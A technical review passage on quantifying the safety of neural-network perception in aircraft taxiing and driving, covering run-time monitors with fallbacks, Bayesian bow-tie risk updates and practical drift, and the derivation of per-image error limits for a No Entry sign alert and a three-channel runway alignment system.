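Together, run-time monitoring and perception failover are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted function takes over from a complex one when a monitor detects danger. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001. In that design, a decision module switches control to a verified fallback whenever the system approaches the edge of its safe range. Engineers can then prove that the monitor and the fallback will keep the aircraft on the runway even when the network is wrong, without having to prove that the network is right about every image.

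*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a version that Collins Aerospace built for the taxiing network. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. One uses GPS velocity, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. The software continually selects the monitor with the highest confidence and then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

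To test the design, the Collins team deliberately used badly trained networks. In one demonstration, a network trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A few such demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they cannot provide an integrity value for the bow tie.

Whether such a barrier deserves a high integrity depends largely on the monitor, which must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to help. Asaadi and colleagues had their monitor predict the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead, an interval based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. At 25 knots, an aircraft covers about 26 metres in that time. A monitor that reacts two seconds late would be of little use, even if it measured the current offset perfectly.

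The monitor also has to avoid both missed alarms and false alarms. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines a correct monitor as one that raises an alarm for every unsafe sequence of observations and for no safe one. A missed alarm can end in an overrun, and a false alarm can stop an aircraft on a runway needlessly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses a one-sided standard, under which a "cautious" monitor never rates the risk lower than an ideal monitor would. Even the ideal monitor works only from sensor reports, so its risk estimate can be wrong if the sensors put an object in the wrong place.

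The monitor must not fail for the same reason as the network. Standing water that hides the centreline could cause both the network and an image-processing monitor to fail, but it would not affect GPS. The network's own uncertainty estimates are not a sufficient check. *GURU* notes that these estimates get worse when the inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check is most needed.

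Asaadi and colleagues tested a monitor that used a probabilistic model to estimate the aircraft's true position from the camera image, the network's outputs and recent motion. It raised an alarm when the estimated probability of an offset violation was 30% or more. In a simulation with an overcast midday sky, they tested a network trained on clear-weather images. The monitor detected 99% of the actual violations, compared with 1% for the network's own estimates, but it also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within its limit. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the monitor detected only 80% of the violations, compared with the network's 20%.

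Missing one violation in five is a poor result for a safety barrier. The monitor also used the same camera as the network, and part of it was itself a learned model made of 280 decision trees. Asaadi and colleagues left verifying the monitor's software to later work, but expected its simple structure to make that easier.

Cofer asks whether engineers can, in general, define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Simple monitors often perform too poorly to let the system do its job, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call a major bottleneck in *Synergistic Simplex*. They let the monitor use the network's outputs, which run-time assurance normally forbids, and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. Even with such a proof, engineers building a bow tie still have to measure how often the barrier succeeds in the stated conditions.

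### From test results to an integrity

Denney and Pai use safety indicators to update risk from operation. An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an amount of exposure, such as "no more than one lateral overrun in a million taxi operations". They attach indicators to the events and barriers in the bow tie, so a bad reading can be traced to a particular part of the safety architecture.

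The worked example concerns the perception failover barrier. Before the aircraft enters service, the barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests in the stated context and fails in 8. The simplest estimate of its integrity is 24/32 = 0.75. To represent the uncertainty as well, the example uses a beta distribution, a curve over all possible values of the integrity *p*. Beta(24, 8) has a mean of exactly 0.75 and peaks near it. With the same success rate in 3,200 tests, the curve would have the same mean but be much narrower.

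After deployment, the operator wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway. It relaxes the barrier, so that the network stays engaged through larger deviations than the safety case allowed. In the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times. Bayes' theorem combines the old curve with the new data by multiplying them:

*p*²³(1 − *p*)⁷ × *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴ = *p*²⁹(1 − *p*)¹¹

The left-hand factor has the shape of Beta(24, 8), and the other is, apart from a constant, the probability of six successes and four failures. Their product has the shape of Beta(30, 12), so the engineer only has to add the new successes to the first number and the new failures to the second. The updated integrity is 30/42 = 0.714.

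Denney and Pai insist that a disengagement that comes later than the original safety case allowed still counts as a failure, even though the new setting permits it. If the operator changed the definition of failure along with the barrier, the record would show no deterioration.

The same data also changes the estimated probability of one of the threats, obscured markings. Denney and Pai initially assume that the markings are obscured on 5% of operations, with the uncertainty of an estimate based on 10 cases in 200. Perception failover can fail only when it is used, so they infer that the markings were obscured on four of the ten new operations. This raises the estimate to 14 cases in 210, or 6.67%.

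### From integrity to overruns

When Denney and Pai enter both changes in the bow tie, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.5998 to 2.386 in 100,000 operations. Both totals fit a short formula:

*P*(overrun) ≈ 0.000001 + *P*(markings obscured) × (1 − failover integrity) × 0.0012

The two constants are inferred from the published totals. The 0.000001 is the contribution of controller malfunctions, and 0.0012 is the probability that all the other barriers against obscured markings fail, including the brakes. Before and after the change, the formula gives:

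0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.0012 = 0.0000160

0.000001 + 0.0667 × 0.286 × 0.0012 = 0.0000239

About 94% of the baseline risk therefore comes through the obscured markings, where perception failover is the weakest barrier with a known value.

Denney and Pai express the change as a risk ratio, the current probability divided by the approved baseline. Here the ratio is 2.386/1.5998, or about 1.49. The overrun stays in cell 4D of the risk matrix, so an operator who looked only at the matrix would see no change. They conclude from the unchanged cell that the relaxation may be acceptably safe, but point out that the ratio shows an increase in risk.

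Next, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the emergency brakes come on. The integrity of the braking barrier falls to about 0.96, and the probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, which is ten times the previous figure and 15 times the baseline. The tenfold jump implies that the barrier's integrity was originally about 0.996, so the brakes now fail in about 4% of cases instead of 0.4%. Denney and Pai judge that the risk now exceeds the target, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

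### Practical drift

Denney and Pai use this sequence to illustrate practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins through small changes that each seem harmless. The operator does not intend to undermine safety, but relaxes one measure to save time. When nothing bad happens, the good record makes the next relaxation easier to justify. They compare this to driving with the flow of traffic when everyone is above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

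A record without overruns is weak evidence that the risk has not risen. At 2.4 overruns per 10,000 operations, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without one is 79%, compared with 98% at the original baseline. An operator who waits for an overrun will probably not notice that the risk has risen 15-fold. Barrier failures are much more frequent than overruns, so an operator who tracks them can notice the change sooner. Denney and Pai also suggest fitting a line to successive risk ratios, since an upward slope would be a sign of drift even if each step is small.

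*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) sets out what operators should do with the results. If the risk of the harmful event rises above the target, they should stop operating, reassess the risk, and redesign the system or add new measures. If it rises but stays below the target, they can strengthen the weak barrier or accept the extra risk. If the harmful event becomes more common although every known threat and barrier performs as expected, Denney and colleagues take this as a sign that the design is incomplete. In a bow tie, the likely explanation is a missing threat or a dependence between barriers.

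Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from changes in its environment. Their first risk ratio, 1.49, combines the two. If the rate of obscured markings had stayed at 5% and only the failover integrity had fallen, the formula above would give 1.81 overruns per 100,000 and a ratio of 1.13. Most of the increase therefore comes from the more frequent obscured markings, and an operator who restored the failover barrier to its old setting would remove only a small part of it.

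### Counting demands

A more serious problem is that the counts are inconsistent. Denney and Pai update the barrier by treating the ten operations as ten demands on perception failover, with six successes and four failures. But they update the threat by inferring that the markings were obscured only four times. In that case, the other six operations placed no demand on the barrier and cannot count as successes. Four failures in four demands would give Beta(24, 12) and an integrity of 0.667. Alternatively, if there were ten demands, the markings must have been obscured ten times.

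| Reading of the ten operations | Markings obscured | Failover integrity | Overruns per 100,000 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: four obscured, ten demands | 6.7% | 0.714 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Four obscured, four demands | 6.7% | 0.667 | 2.77 | 1.73 |
| Ten obscured, ten demands | 9.5% | 0.714 | 3.37 | 2.10 |

Both consistent readings give a higher risk than the published one. The difference is modest after only ten operations, but it would grow over time because Denney and Pai count every operation without a failure as a success. Suppose that the markings are obscured on 50 of the next 1,000 operations and that the barrier fails every time. Their definition would record 950 successes and raise the barrier's integrity from 0.75 to 0.94, even though the barrier failed whenever it was needed. The operator has to log each demand on the barrier, so that operations that don't need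 it aren't counted as successes.

The indicator for this barrier has a different weakness, which is that it can often raise false alarms. Denney and Pai want evidence that the integrity is at least one standard deviation above its earlier mean, or about 0.825, and from this they derive a limit of two failures in ten operations. The four failures in the example exceed this limit. But if all ten operations called on the barrier, a barrier whose integrity was still exactly 0.75 would exceed the limit 47% of the time, so an alarm would be weak evidence of deterioration. A longer observation period would help but would also delay the warning.

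If the true rate of obscured runways were 5%, four or more in ten operations would occur about once in a thousand such batches. The update raises the estimate only from 5% to 6.67% because the earlier belief counts as much as 200 operations. An engineer would do better to find out why the markings had disappeared than to rely on the updated estimate, since the 5% may never have applied to that runway.

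### Can the data support such small probabilities?

Denney and Pai use an illustrative target of one overrun per million taxi operations across all conditions. They assume that the baseline meets this target, but the baseline they calculate is 16 per million. They also derive a target for the dusk scenario by assuming that it accounts for 10% of operations, or 100,000 in every million, and allowing one overrun in those 100,000. The baseline of 1.6 per 100,000 misses this target too, even though it includes only two of the possible threats. The scenario target is also too generous, because it gives the dusk scenario the whole allowance for a million operations and leaves none for the other 90%.

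The numbers in this example are invented, and correcting them would not invalidate the method. It is less clear whether anyone could obtain real numbers of this size. To show with 95% confidence that overruns occur less than once per million operations, an operator would need about three million operations without one. A bow tie multiplies the results of much smaller tests, but the product is still uncertain. After 24 successes in 32 tests, the integrity of perception failover could plausibly lie between roughly 0.6 and 0.9. Across that range, the calculated probability of an overrun changes by a factor of about three, even if every other number is exact. The prototype in AdvoCATE uses only the mean of each distribution, so its result does not include this spread. Denney and Pai plan to add it.

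They acknowledge the doubts about such rare events and reply that relative measures such as the risk ratio are a step towards avoiding them. Denney, Menzies and Pai put it more bluntly in their 2023 slides, writing, "The goal is insight, not numbers". The reply has some force, because an error that affects both probabilities equally mostly cancels out in the ratio. If the constant 0.0012 in the formula above should be 0.012, the baseline is wrong by a factor of more than nine, but the risk ratio changes only from 1.49 to 1.52.

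But the ratio cannot show whether the baseline was acceptable, and it does not cancel errors in modelling how the barriers interact. If the operator lets the network stay engaged for longer, the aircraft will probably be further from the centreline when the brakes come on, with less room to stop. Relaxing perception failover may therefore also make the brakes less effective. An update that changes the two integrities separately will not reflect this until someone measures the brakes under the new setting. The risk ratio is useful as a warning, but an operator needs other evidence to claim that the target has been met.

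### Recalculating risk during a drive

Denney and Pai revise the risk between missions, over weeks or years and possibly across a whole fleet. ReSonAte, the 2021 framework behind the street example, recalculates it while the car is moving. Hartsell and colleagues multiply through the barriers as in that example, but they use rates per minute and let each integrity depend on the current weather, faults and monitor readings, written together as *s*:

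*R*(*e*₂ | *s*) = *R*(*e*₁ | *s*) × (1 − *P*(*b*₁ | *s*)) × … × (1 − *P*(*b*ₙ | *s*))

Here *e*₁ is the earlier event, *e*₂ is the later one, and *P*(*b* | *s*) is the integrity of a barrier in those conditions. The method converts the resulting collision rate *λ* into a probability over *t* minutes using 1 − e^(−*λt*). For example, a rate of 0.5 collisions per minute gives a 39% chance of at least one collision in the next minute.

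The integrity of the driving network depends on seven monitor readings. Six are yes-or-no, for blur and blockage in each of three cameras, and the seventh measures how unfamiliar the scene is. The six alone have 64 possible combinations, so the 300 training scenes would provide fewer than five examples of each on average. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each reading separately and combine the results, assuming that the readings are independent. This requires much less data, but the model may be wrong about combinations such as a blurred camera in glaring light, where two problems together may be much worse than either alone.

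The test used 46 driving scenes with varying cloud and rain, and added bright light, blurred images and partly blocked cameras. The simulated car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute over 608 runs. The estimated collision rates were close to the observed rates up to about one collision per minute, and too high above that. For a safety monitor, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it, although it could cause unnecessary stops.

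Hartsell and colleagues also compared the changing estimates with a constant rate of 0.829. They calculated how probable each made the collisions that happened, and got a log-likelihood of −709.8 for the changing estimates and −740.7 for the constant. They call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 26 trillion to one. Over 608 runs, this is an average improvement of only about 5% in the probability assigned to each result. The comparison put ReSonAte at a disadvantage in one respect, because the constant came from the test results themselves and no designer could have known it beforehand.

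The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened the processing cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel almost 3 metres further before responding if it had to wait for each cycle to finish. To avoid this delay, an engineer would have to run the monitors in parallel with the driving network or make them faster.

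A smaller experiment with a simulated underwater vehicle shows how such estimates could guide a response. The vehicle was following a pipeline when one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency. The estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the work among the thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues describe this result as preliminary because they were still checking the estimates against a larger set of runs.

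ReSonAte and Denney and Pai's taxiing method detect different kinds of change. ReSonAte can respond to rain within a fraction of a second, but its table of how rain affects each barrier doesn't change after the simulations. If the radar brake performed worse on real roads than in the simulator, the risk estimate would remain too low on every drive. Denney and Pai's method could correct the estimate of the brake's integrity after enough recorded failures, but it could not warn a car that was about to crash. Hartsell and colleagues list learning from operational data as future work, which would combine the two approaches.

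More recent methods attach live evidence to the written safety argument instead of a bow tie. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) calculates confidence values for the argument about a vehicle's learned object detector and links them to evidence from operation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) addresses the problem that a large body of old evidence can outweigh a new warning. This problem also affects the taxiing example.

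Herd and Heinemann use the example of a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7%. If it then missed ten cones in a row on the road, including them in the count would lower the detection rate only to 95.3%. They therefore divide confidence in each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Periods without violations raise the belief gradually. When the network misses too large a share of the nearby cones, their rule immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. They demonstrated the method in a driving simulator and acknowledge that it gives up exact Bayesian updating to respond faster. The result is useful for deciding when to intervene, but an engineer should not enter it in a bow tie as the probability that the detector works.

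## An aircraft braking alert: from a safety target to an error rate per image

Denney and Pai's taxiing example works from test results towards the risk of an overrun. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works in the opposite direction, from how often a warning system may fail to how many images its neural network may get wrong.

The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. These signs mark places such as taxiways reserved for traffic in the other direction. The network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign. A simple counting rule then checks whether the network found a sign in enough recent images, and if so, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. Pai adapts the design from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The full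 system can also brake the aircraft by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

### From severity to a target

A quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a failure, usually per flight hour. The worse the effects of the failure, the lower this probability must be. FAA guidance cited by Pai allows a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, once in a thousand flight hours. For a critical function such as flight control, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

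Pai rates a missing alert as minor, so it does not need a strict limit. An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign could hit something, but the pilots are also looking for signs and would normally brake without being told. In bow-tie terms, their lookout is the main prevention barrier, and the alert is an extra one for moments when they are distracted.

The rating therefore depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, compares three uses of a network that reads runway signs. Each has a development assurance level, a grade from A (strictest) to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a function. The network needs only level D if it informs a pilot who remains fully in charge, level C if it can also trigger an emergency stop, and level A or B if the aircraft drives itself. *Runway Sign Classifier*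 (2023) also assigns level A or B to a version that feeds an autonomous control system.

A minor rating is reasonable only if the pilots can usually see the signs that the camera misses. Low sun or heavy rain may hide a sign from both the camera and the pilots. Pilots who trust the alert may also look out less carefully, which would weaken the main barrier.

Pai uses a fault tree to divide the permitted failures among the parts of the system. The alert can malfunction because of the cockpit warning system, the controller, a random hardware fault or the learned component, which consists of the network and its counting rule. The learned component is allowed to miss signs on 4 flights in 10,000, about a tenth of the overall limit of 4 in 1,000 for the four-hour flight that Pai assumes. Pai also assumes two No Entry signs per flight and halves the component's figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai describes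 the result as a limit per flight or taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes sense only if the result is a limit per sign.

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as equivalent to a system that is out of action. An alert can also be missing while every component is running, because the network has not recognised the sign. A self-test may find a dead computer, but it will not detect this kind of failure.

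### Why software had no failure probabilities

Aviation engineers normally set numerical failure limits for hardware and leave software out of the calculation. The main guidelines avoid failure probabilities for software because its failures come from mistakes in development, not from wear. Developers must instead follow a process for finding and correcting mistakes, and the development assurance level determines how demanding that process is.

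According to *Bounding the Black Box*, nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the standard for airborne software. But DO-178 certification relies on reviewers tracing each line of code to a requirement, which they cannot do for a neural network's parameters.

Pai therefore gives the network a failure probability that, as in the street example, comes from how often each image *x* occurs in service:

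*P*(failure) = sum of *P*(*x*) over all images *x* that the network gets wrong

Pai enters this kind of failure in the fault tree next to random hardware faults, and acknowledges that doing so departs from normal practice.

### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The counting rule uses a window of 12 images. Pai lists the figures behind this number and leaves the derivation to Dmitriev and colleagues, but the main steps are easy to reconstruct. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second every second, and the system must detect signs up to 85 metres away.

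Distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres

Braking distance: 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres

Distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres

Time left for detection: 18.9 / 15.43 = 1.2 seconds

Twelve images in 1.2 seconds implies that the network processes about ten per second. At a slower taxi speed of 20 knots, the system would have 4.4 seconds by the same calculation, which would give it far more chances to recognise the sign.

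The window also depends on good braking. If a wet surface halved the deceleration, an aircraft at 30 knots would need 86 metres to react and stop, and the window would disappear. Rain could cause this while also making the sign harder to see.

### From twelve images to a miss rate

The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose for now that each image is an independent trial. One particular pattern of 7 misses and 5 detections then has a probability of *p*⁷(1 − *p*)⁵, and there are 792 such patterns. For *p* = 0.1:

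792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468

The full calculation adds the patterns with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 misses. This is the binomial formula, in which C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12:

*P*(sign not confirmed) = sum from *i* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

With a miss rate of 10%, the total failure probability is 0.0000502, or about 5 failures in 100,000 signs, which is a quarter of the permitted 2 in 10,000. The probability reaches the limit at a miss rate of about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, so the network must detect the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one.

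Dmitriev and colleagues had required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of up to 19%, using a rougher approximation. Under the binomial formula, that combination fails on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Counting over 12 images allows the network to miss the sign in a much larger share of images. If the system relied on a single image, the network could miss the sign in no more than 0.02% of images. With 12 images, even if the limit per sign were a million times lower, the tolerable miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 1.6%. An eightfold improvement in the network would apparently make the system a million times safer, which is a good reason to examine the assumption of independence.

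### How many test images

The true miss rate is unknown, and a test only estimates it. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to calculate how many independent images the estimate needs:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and *δ* is an upper limit on the probability of a larger difference. Pai sets *δ* to 0.001 and *ε* to 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%:

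*n* ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²), or at least 26,393 images

If the network misses 10% of these images, its true miss rate is very likely below 11.2%. The binomial formula then gives about 1 failure in 10,000, half the limit. Halving *ε* would require four times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so the sample size it gives is often larger than necessary. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number, and for a miss rate near 10% it gives about 6,800 images. Both calculations require images that are independent and representative of real operation. Developers could collect 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches by using all 12 images from each one. But if the images from one approach are nearly identical, they provide little more information than a single image, and the test may need 26,393 separate approaches.

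Pai also limits the share of misses in a single window to 18.7%, one standard deviation above the expected share. Three misses out of 12 exceed this limit, and a network that misses 10% of images at random would miss at least three on 11% of signs. The limit is therefore more useful as a warning than as a requirement for every window.

The requirements do not yet account separately for noisy or otherwise disturbed images. Pai proposes dividing the 12.4% between errors on these images and errors on ordinary ones, but leaves the division to later work.

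### When the images fail together

Suppose a smear of rain on the lens hides the sign in all 12 images on 10% of approaches. The network still misses the sign in 10% of images overall, but it fails to confirm 10% of signs. That rate is about 2,000 times the binomial result and 500 times the limit.

Real errors may be less closely linked. In a simple intermediate case, a network misses 10% of images overall but has a 50% chance of missing the sign again after each miss. It fails on about 1.1% of signs.

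| Chance that the next image is also a miss | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent images) | 5 in 100,000 | One quarter |
| 50% | 1.1 in 100 | 54 times |
| 100% | 10 in 100 | 500 times |

Even rare cases of complete failure matter. If the network otherwise behaves as Pai assumes, hiding the sign throughout one approach in about 6,700 would use up the whole margin between 5 in 100,000 and 2 in 10,000. The overall miss rate would rise from 10% to only 10.01%, which developers would never notice in a test of individual images.

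Errors on successive images are sometimes independent. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, distinguishes two situations. In the first, the network fails on an isolated image, and changing a single pixel might correct the error, so the network is no more likely than usual to fail on the next image. In the second, the aircraft is in conditions for which the network had little training data or in which the task is inherently harder, and errors tend to follow one another.

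*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies isolated misses, in which a detector loses an object for one frame and finds it again in the next. A rule requiring 6 detections in 12 frames handles these misses well. It offers much less protection when the network fails to recognise a faded sign throughout the approach.

Studies of road vehicles suggest that persistent errors are common enough to matter. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a lidar-based detector that missed a car in three successive measurements, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Software that treated each miss as an independent event with a 5% probability would lower the estimated probability that the car was still there from 99.9% to 11%. When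 Motro and Ghosh added a hidden state that records whether an object is currently detectable, the estimate fell only to 87.5%, and tracking improved with all three detectors they tested.

More recently, *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that predicts when a road-object detector will miss something, using the detector's internal activity over several recent frames. The monitor was as good at predicting failures in the next frame as in the current one, and only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead, which is longer than the detection window for a No Entry sign. The test covered one detector and one dataset, and it recorded only that an object had been missed, not which one. The result supports the idea that difficult conditions last, but it does not show how often the same object remains undetected.

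### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai agrees that successive images are correlated and that the binomial formula's condition is not met, but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. To show that a finished system meets them, engineers must instead test it on realistic, correlated sequences. One of the requirements is the original limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000. A network that missed 10% of signs throughout the approach would pass the test on individual images but exceed this limit.

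That defence is sound as long as somebody runs the test on whole sequences. Pai also makes a less convincing argument. An ideal network is always right, the worst possible network is always wrong, and a network that makes random errors lies between the two. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random errors represent the tolerable worst case, and that a network verified to meet them will also meet the safety objective.

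This does not follow for the miss rate per image. Two networks can both miss 10% of images and have very different chances of failing to confirm a sign. Independent misses are far from the worst case. If every window had either exactly seven misses or none, a network with a 10% miss rate would fail to confirm 17% of signs. The requirement of 90% detection is useful for developing the network, but meeting it does not establish that the system is safe.

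Pai's calculation also requires a working camera that shows the scene faithfully, images that arrive uncorrupted and in order, and operating conditions stable enough to keep the miss rate constant. A smeared lens arguably violates the first requirement, in which case engineers should give it a separate place in the fault tree. But a faded sign or low sun behind it could cause 12 misses in a row even when all these requirements are met.

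### Testing whole approaches

The simplest way to avoid the assumption is to count signs instead of images. If the system confirmed every sign in about 15,000 independent, representative approaches, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. They would not need to know how errors are distributed within each approach.

Such a test is feasible because the target is mild, but it is still hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 5 signs in 100,000 would have a less than even chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. Allowing a few failures would make a good system more likely to pass, but the test would require more approaches.

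*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this kind of count for a different warning system. It measures the share of unsafe test flights in which the monitor gave no alert, or gave one later than a quarter of a second before the failure. Such a flight counts as a miss however accurate the monitor was at other moments.

Developers can also write a requirement that covers a period of time. An aviation case study in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes a runway detector that must remain accurate for ten time units with a probability above 99%. Engineers can test this directly on sequences. To convert it into an error rate for each time unit, they would again have to decide how the errors are related.

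*The missing link* (2021) proposes a way to make that decision explicit in a safety case for road vehicles. For each dangerous sequence of errors, engineers write a formula that gives an upper limit on its probability based on the errors in single frames. They can use a different formula for each set of conditions. For example, rain or snow may cause a car to misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position several times in a row, miscalculate its speed and turn left in front of it. For the runway sign, engineers might justify something close to the binomial formula in clear weather and use a much more pessimistic one in rain.

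The choice of formula can largely determine the result. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle. The tracking software loses the car after misses in 9 consecutive images, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If each image independently had a 10% chance of being a miss, the probability of misses in all 14 images of a given run would be one in 100 trillion. If a miss raised the chance of a miss in the next image to 50%, the probability would be about one in 82,000.

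*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses the same problem in mobile robots. It assumes that an unsafe area that is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, so it gives less credit for repeated observations. Engineers could do the same for the aircraft by treating its 12 images as a smaller number of independent ones. They would still need recorded approaches to choose that number, which would differ between a clear morning and a wet evening.

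### False alarms

Pai's derivation covers only approaches to a real sign, but the system can also raise an alert when there is no sign. A false alert adds to the crew's workload and may cause them to brake unnecessarily. If false alerts happen often, the crew may start to ignore the system.

Pai's fault tree puts missed signs and false confirmations under the same event, with one limit for both, but the derivation allocates the whole limit to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic, and suggests extending the model to include false detections.

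The number of detections needed for an alert affects both kinds of error. The table assumes independent images and, for the last column, an invented false-detection rate of 5% per image.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert per window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 18 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 0.05 in 100,000 |

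The small chance of a false alert adds up because the system has many more opportunities to raise one than to miss a sign. Pai assumes only two signs per flight, whereas ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate windows of 1.2 seconds. If an alert requires 6 detections, about 0.55% of ten-minute taxi operations would include a false alert, which is 14 times the learned component's entire allowance for a flight. Requiring 7 detections would reduce this to about 0.02%, but the network would then have to miss fewer than 8.3% of images.

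False detections can persist too. Motro and Ghosh assume that most false detections on the road come from stationary features that look like an object from a certain angle. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which examines how computer faults affect object detection, therefore looks for false detections that last. It counts an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 frames in a window of 15, the number that a camera recording 30 frames per second captures in a critical reaction time of half a second.

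A counting rule filters out brief false detections, as it does brief misses, but not persistent ones. If the network mistakes a red advertisement for a No Entry sign in every image, requiring 7 detections instead of 6 makes no difference. Pai excludes this case by assuming that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for the sign. At a real airport, developers would have to check that assumption along the taxi routes, or train the network on the objects it confuses with signs.

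A separate monitor could help with persistent misses, but it may create more false alarms. When the best version of *TRIM*'s monitor was set to catch 95% of the frames in which the road-object detector missed something, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames in which the detector missed nothing. *TRIM* recommends combining the monitor's output with other evidence instead of using it alone as an alarm. In the cockpit, such a signal might be more useful for telling pilots that the sign detector is currently unreliable, so that they slow down and rely on their own lookout.

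## A runway alignment system with three neural-network channels

Pai could tolerate a network that misses one image in ten because the braking alert only supports pilots who are already looking for signs. A network that steers the aircraft cannot have such a high error rate. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by GE researchers for the FAA, analyses a hypothetical system that would align an aircraft with the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

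Paul and colleagues assume that a failure would be catastrophic, so the system needs development assurance level A. Denney and Pai rated running off the side of the runway at taxi speed as much less severe, but an aircraft that has just landed is moving much faster.

### Three cameras and one decision

One camera on the nose and one on each wing film the runway. Each camera feeds its own channel, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. From the remaining images, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway, as TaxiNet did. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, receives the three pairs of estimates, calculates a correction and sends it to the autopilot.

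The system has three channels because a single channel cannot detect its own mistakes. If the network misjudges an ordinary image, the filter will generally not block it, and the channel has no second estimate to compare with the first. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They consider one version of the system in which a pilot can override the autopilot and another with no human in control.

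### Missing data and misleading data

The hazard assessment covers three levels, and at each of them the output can be missing or wrong.

| Level | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
| The three channels together | No correction data from any channel | Misleading correction data |
| Inside one network | The filter rejects an out-of-distribution image, so the network produces no output | Noise, tilt or stretching in the image leads to an incorrect output |

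Paul and colleagues classify all six conditions as catastrophic during landing, and note that the list is incomplete.

The input filter replaces a misleading output with no output. This helps as long as the other channels are working, because the flight management system can detect a missing output, whereas a wrong number looks like any other. The benefit disappears if all three filters reject their images at once.

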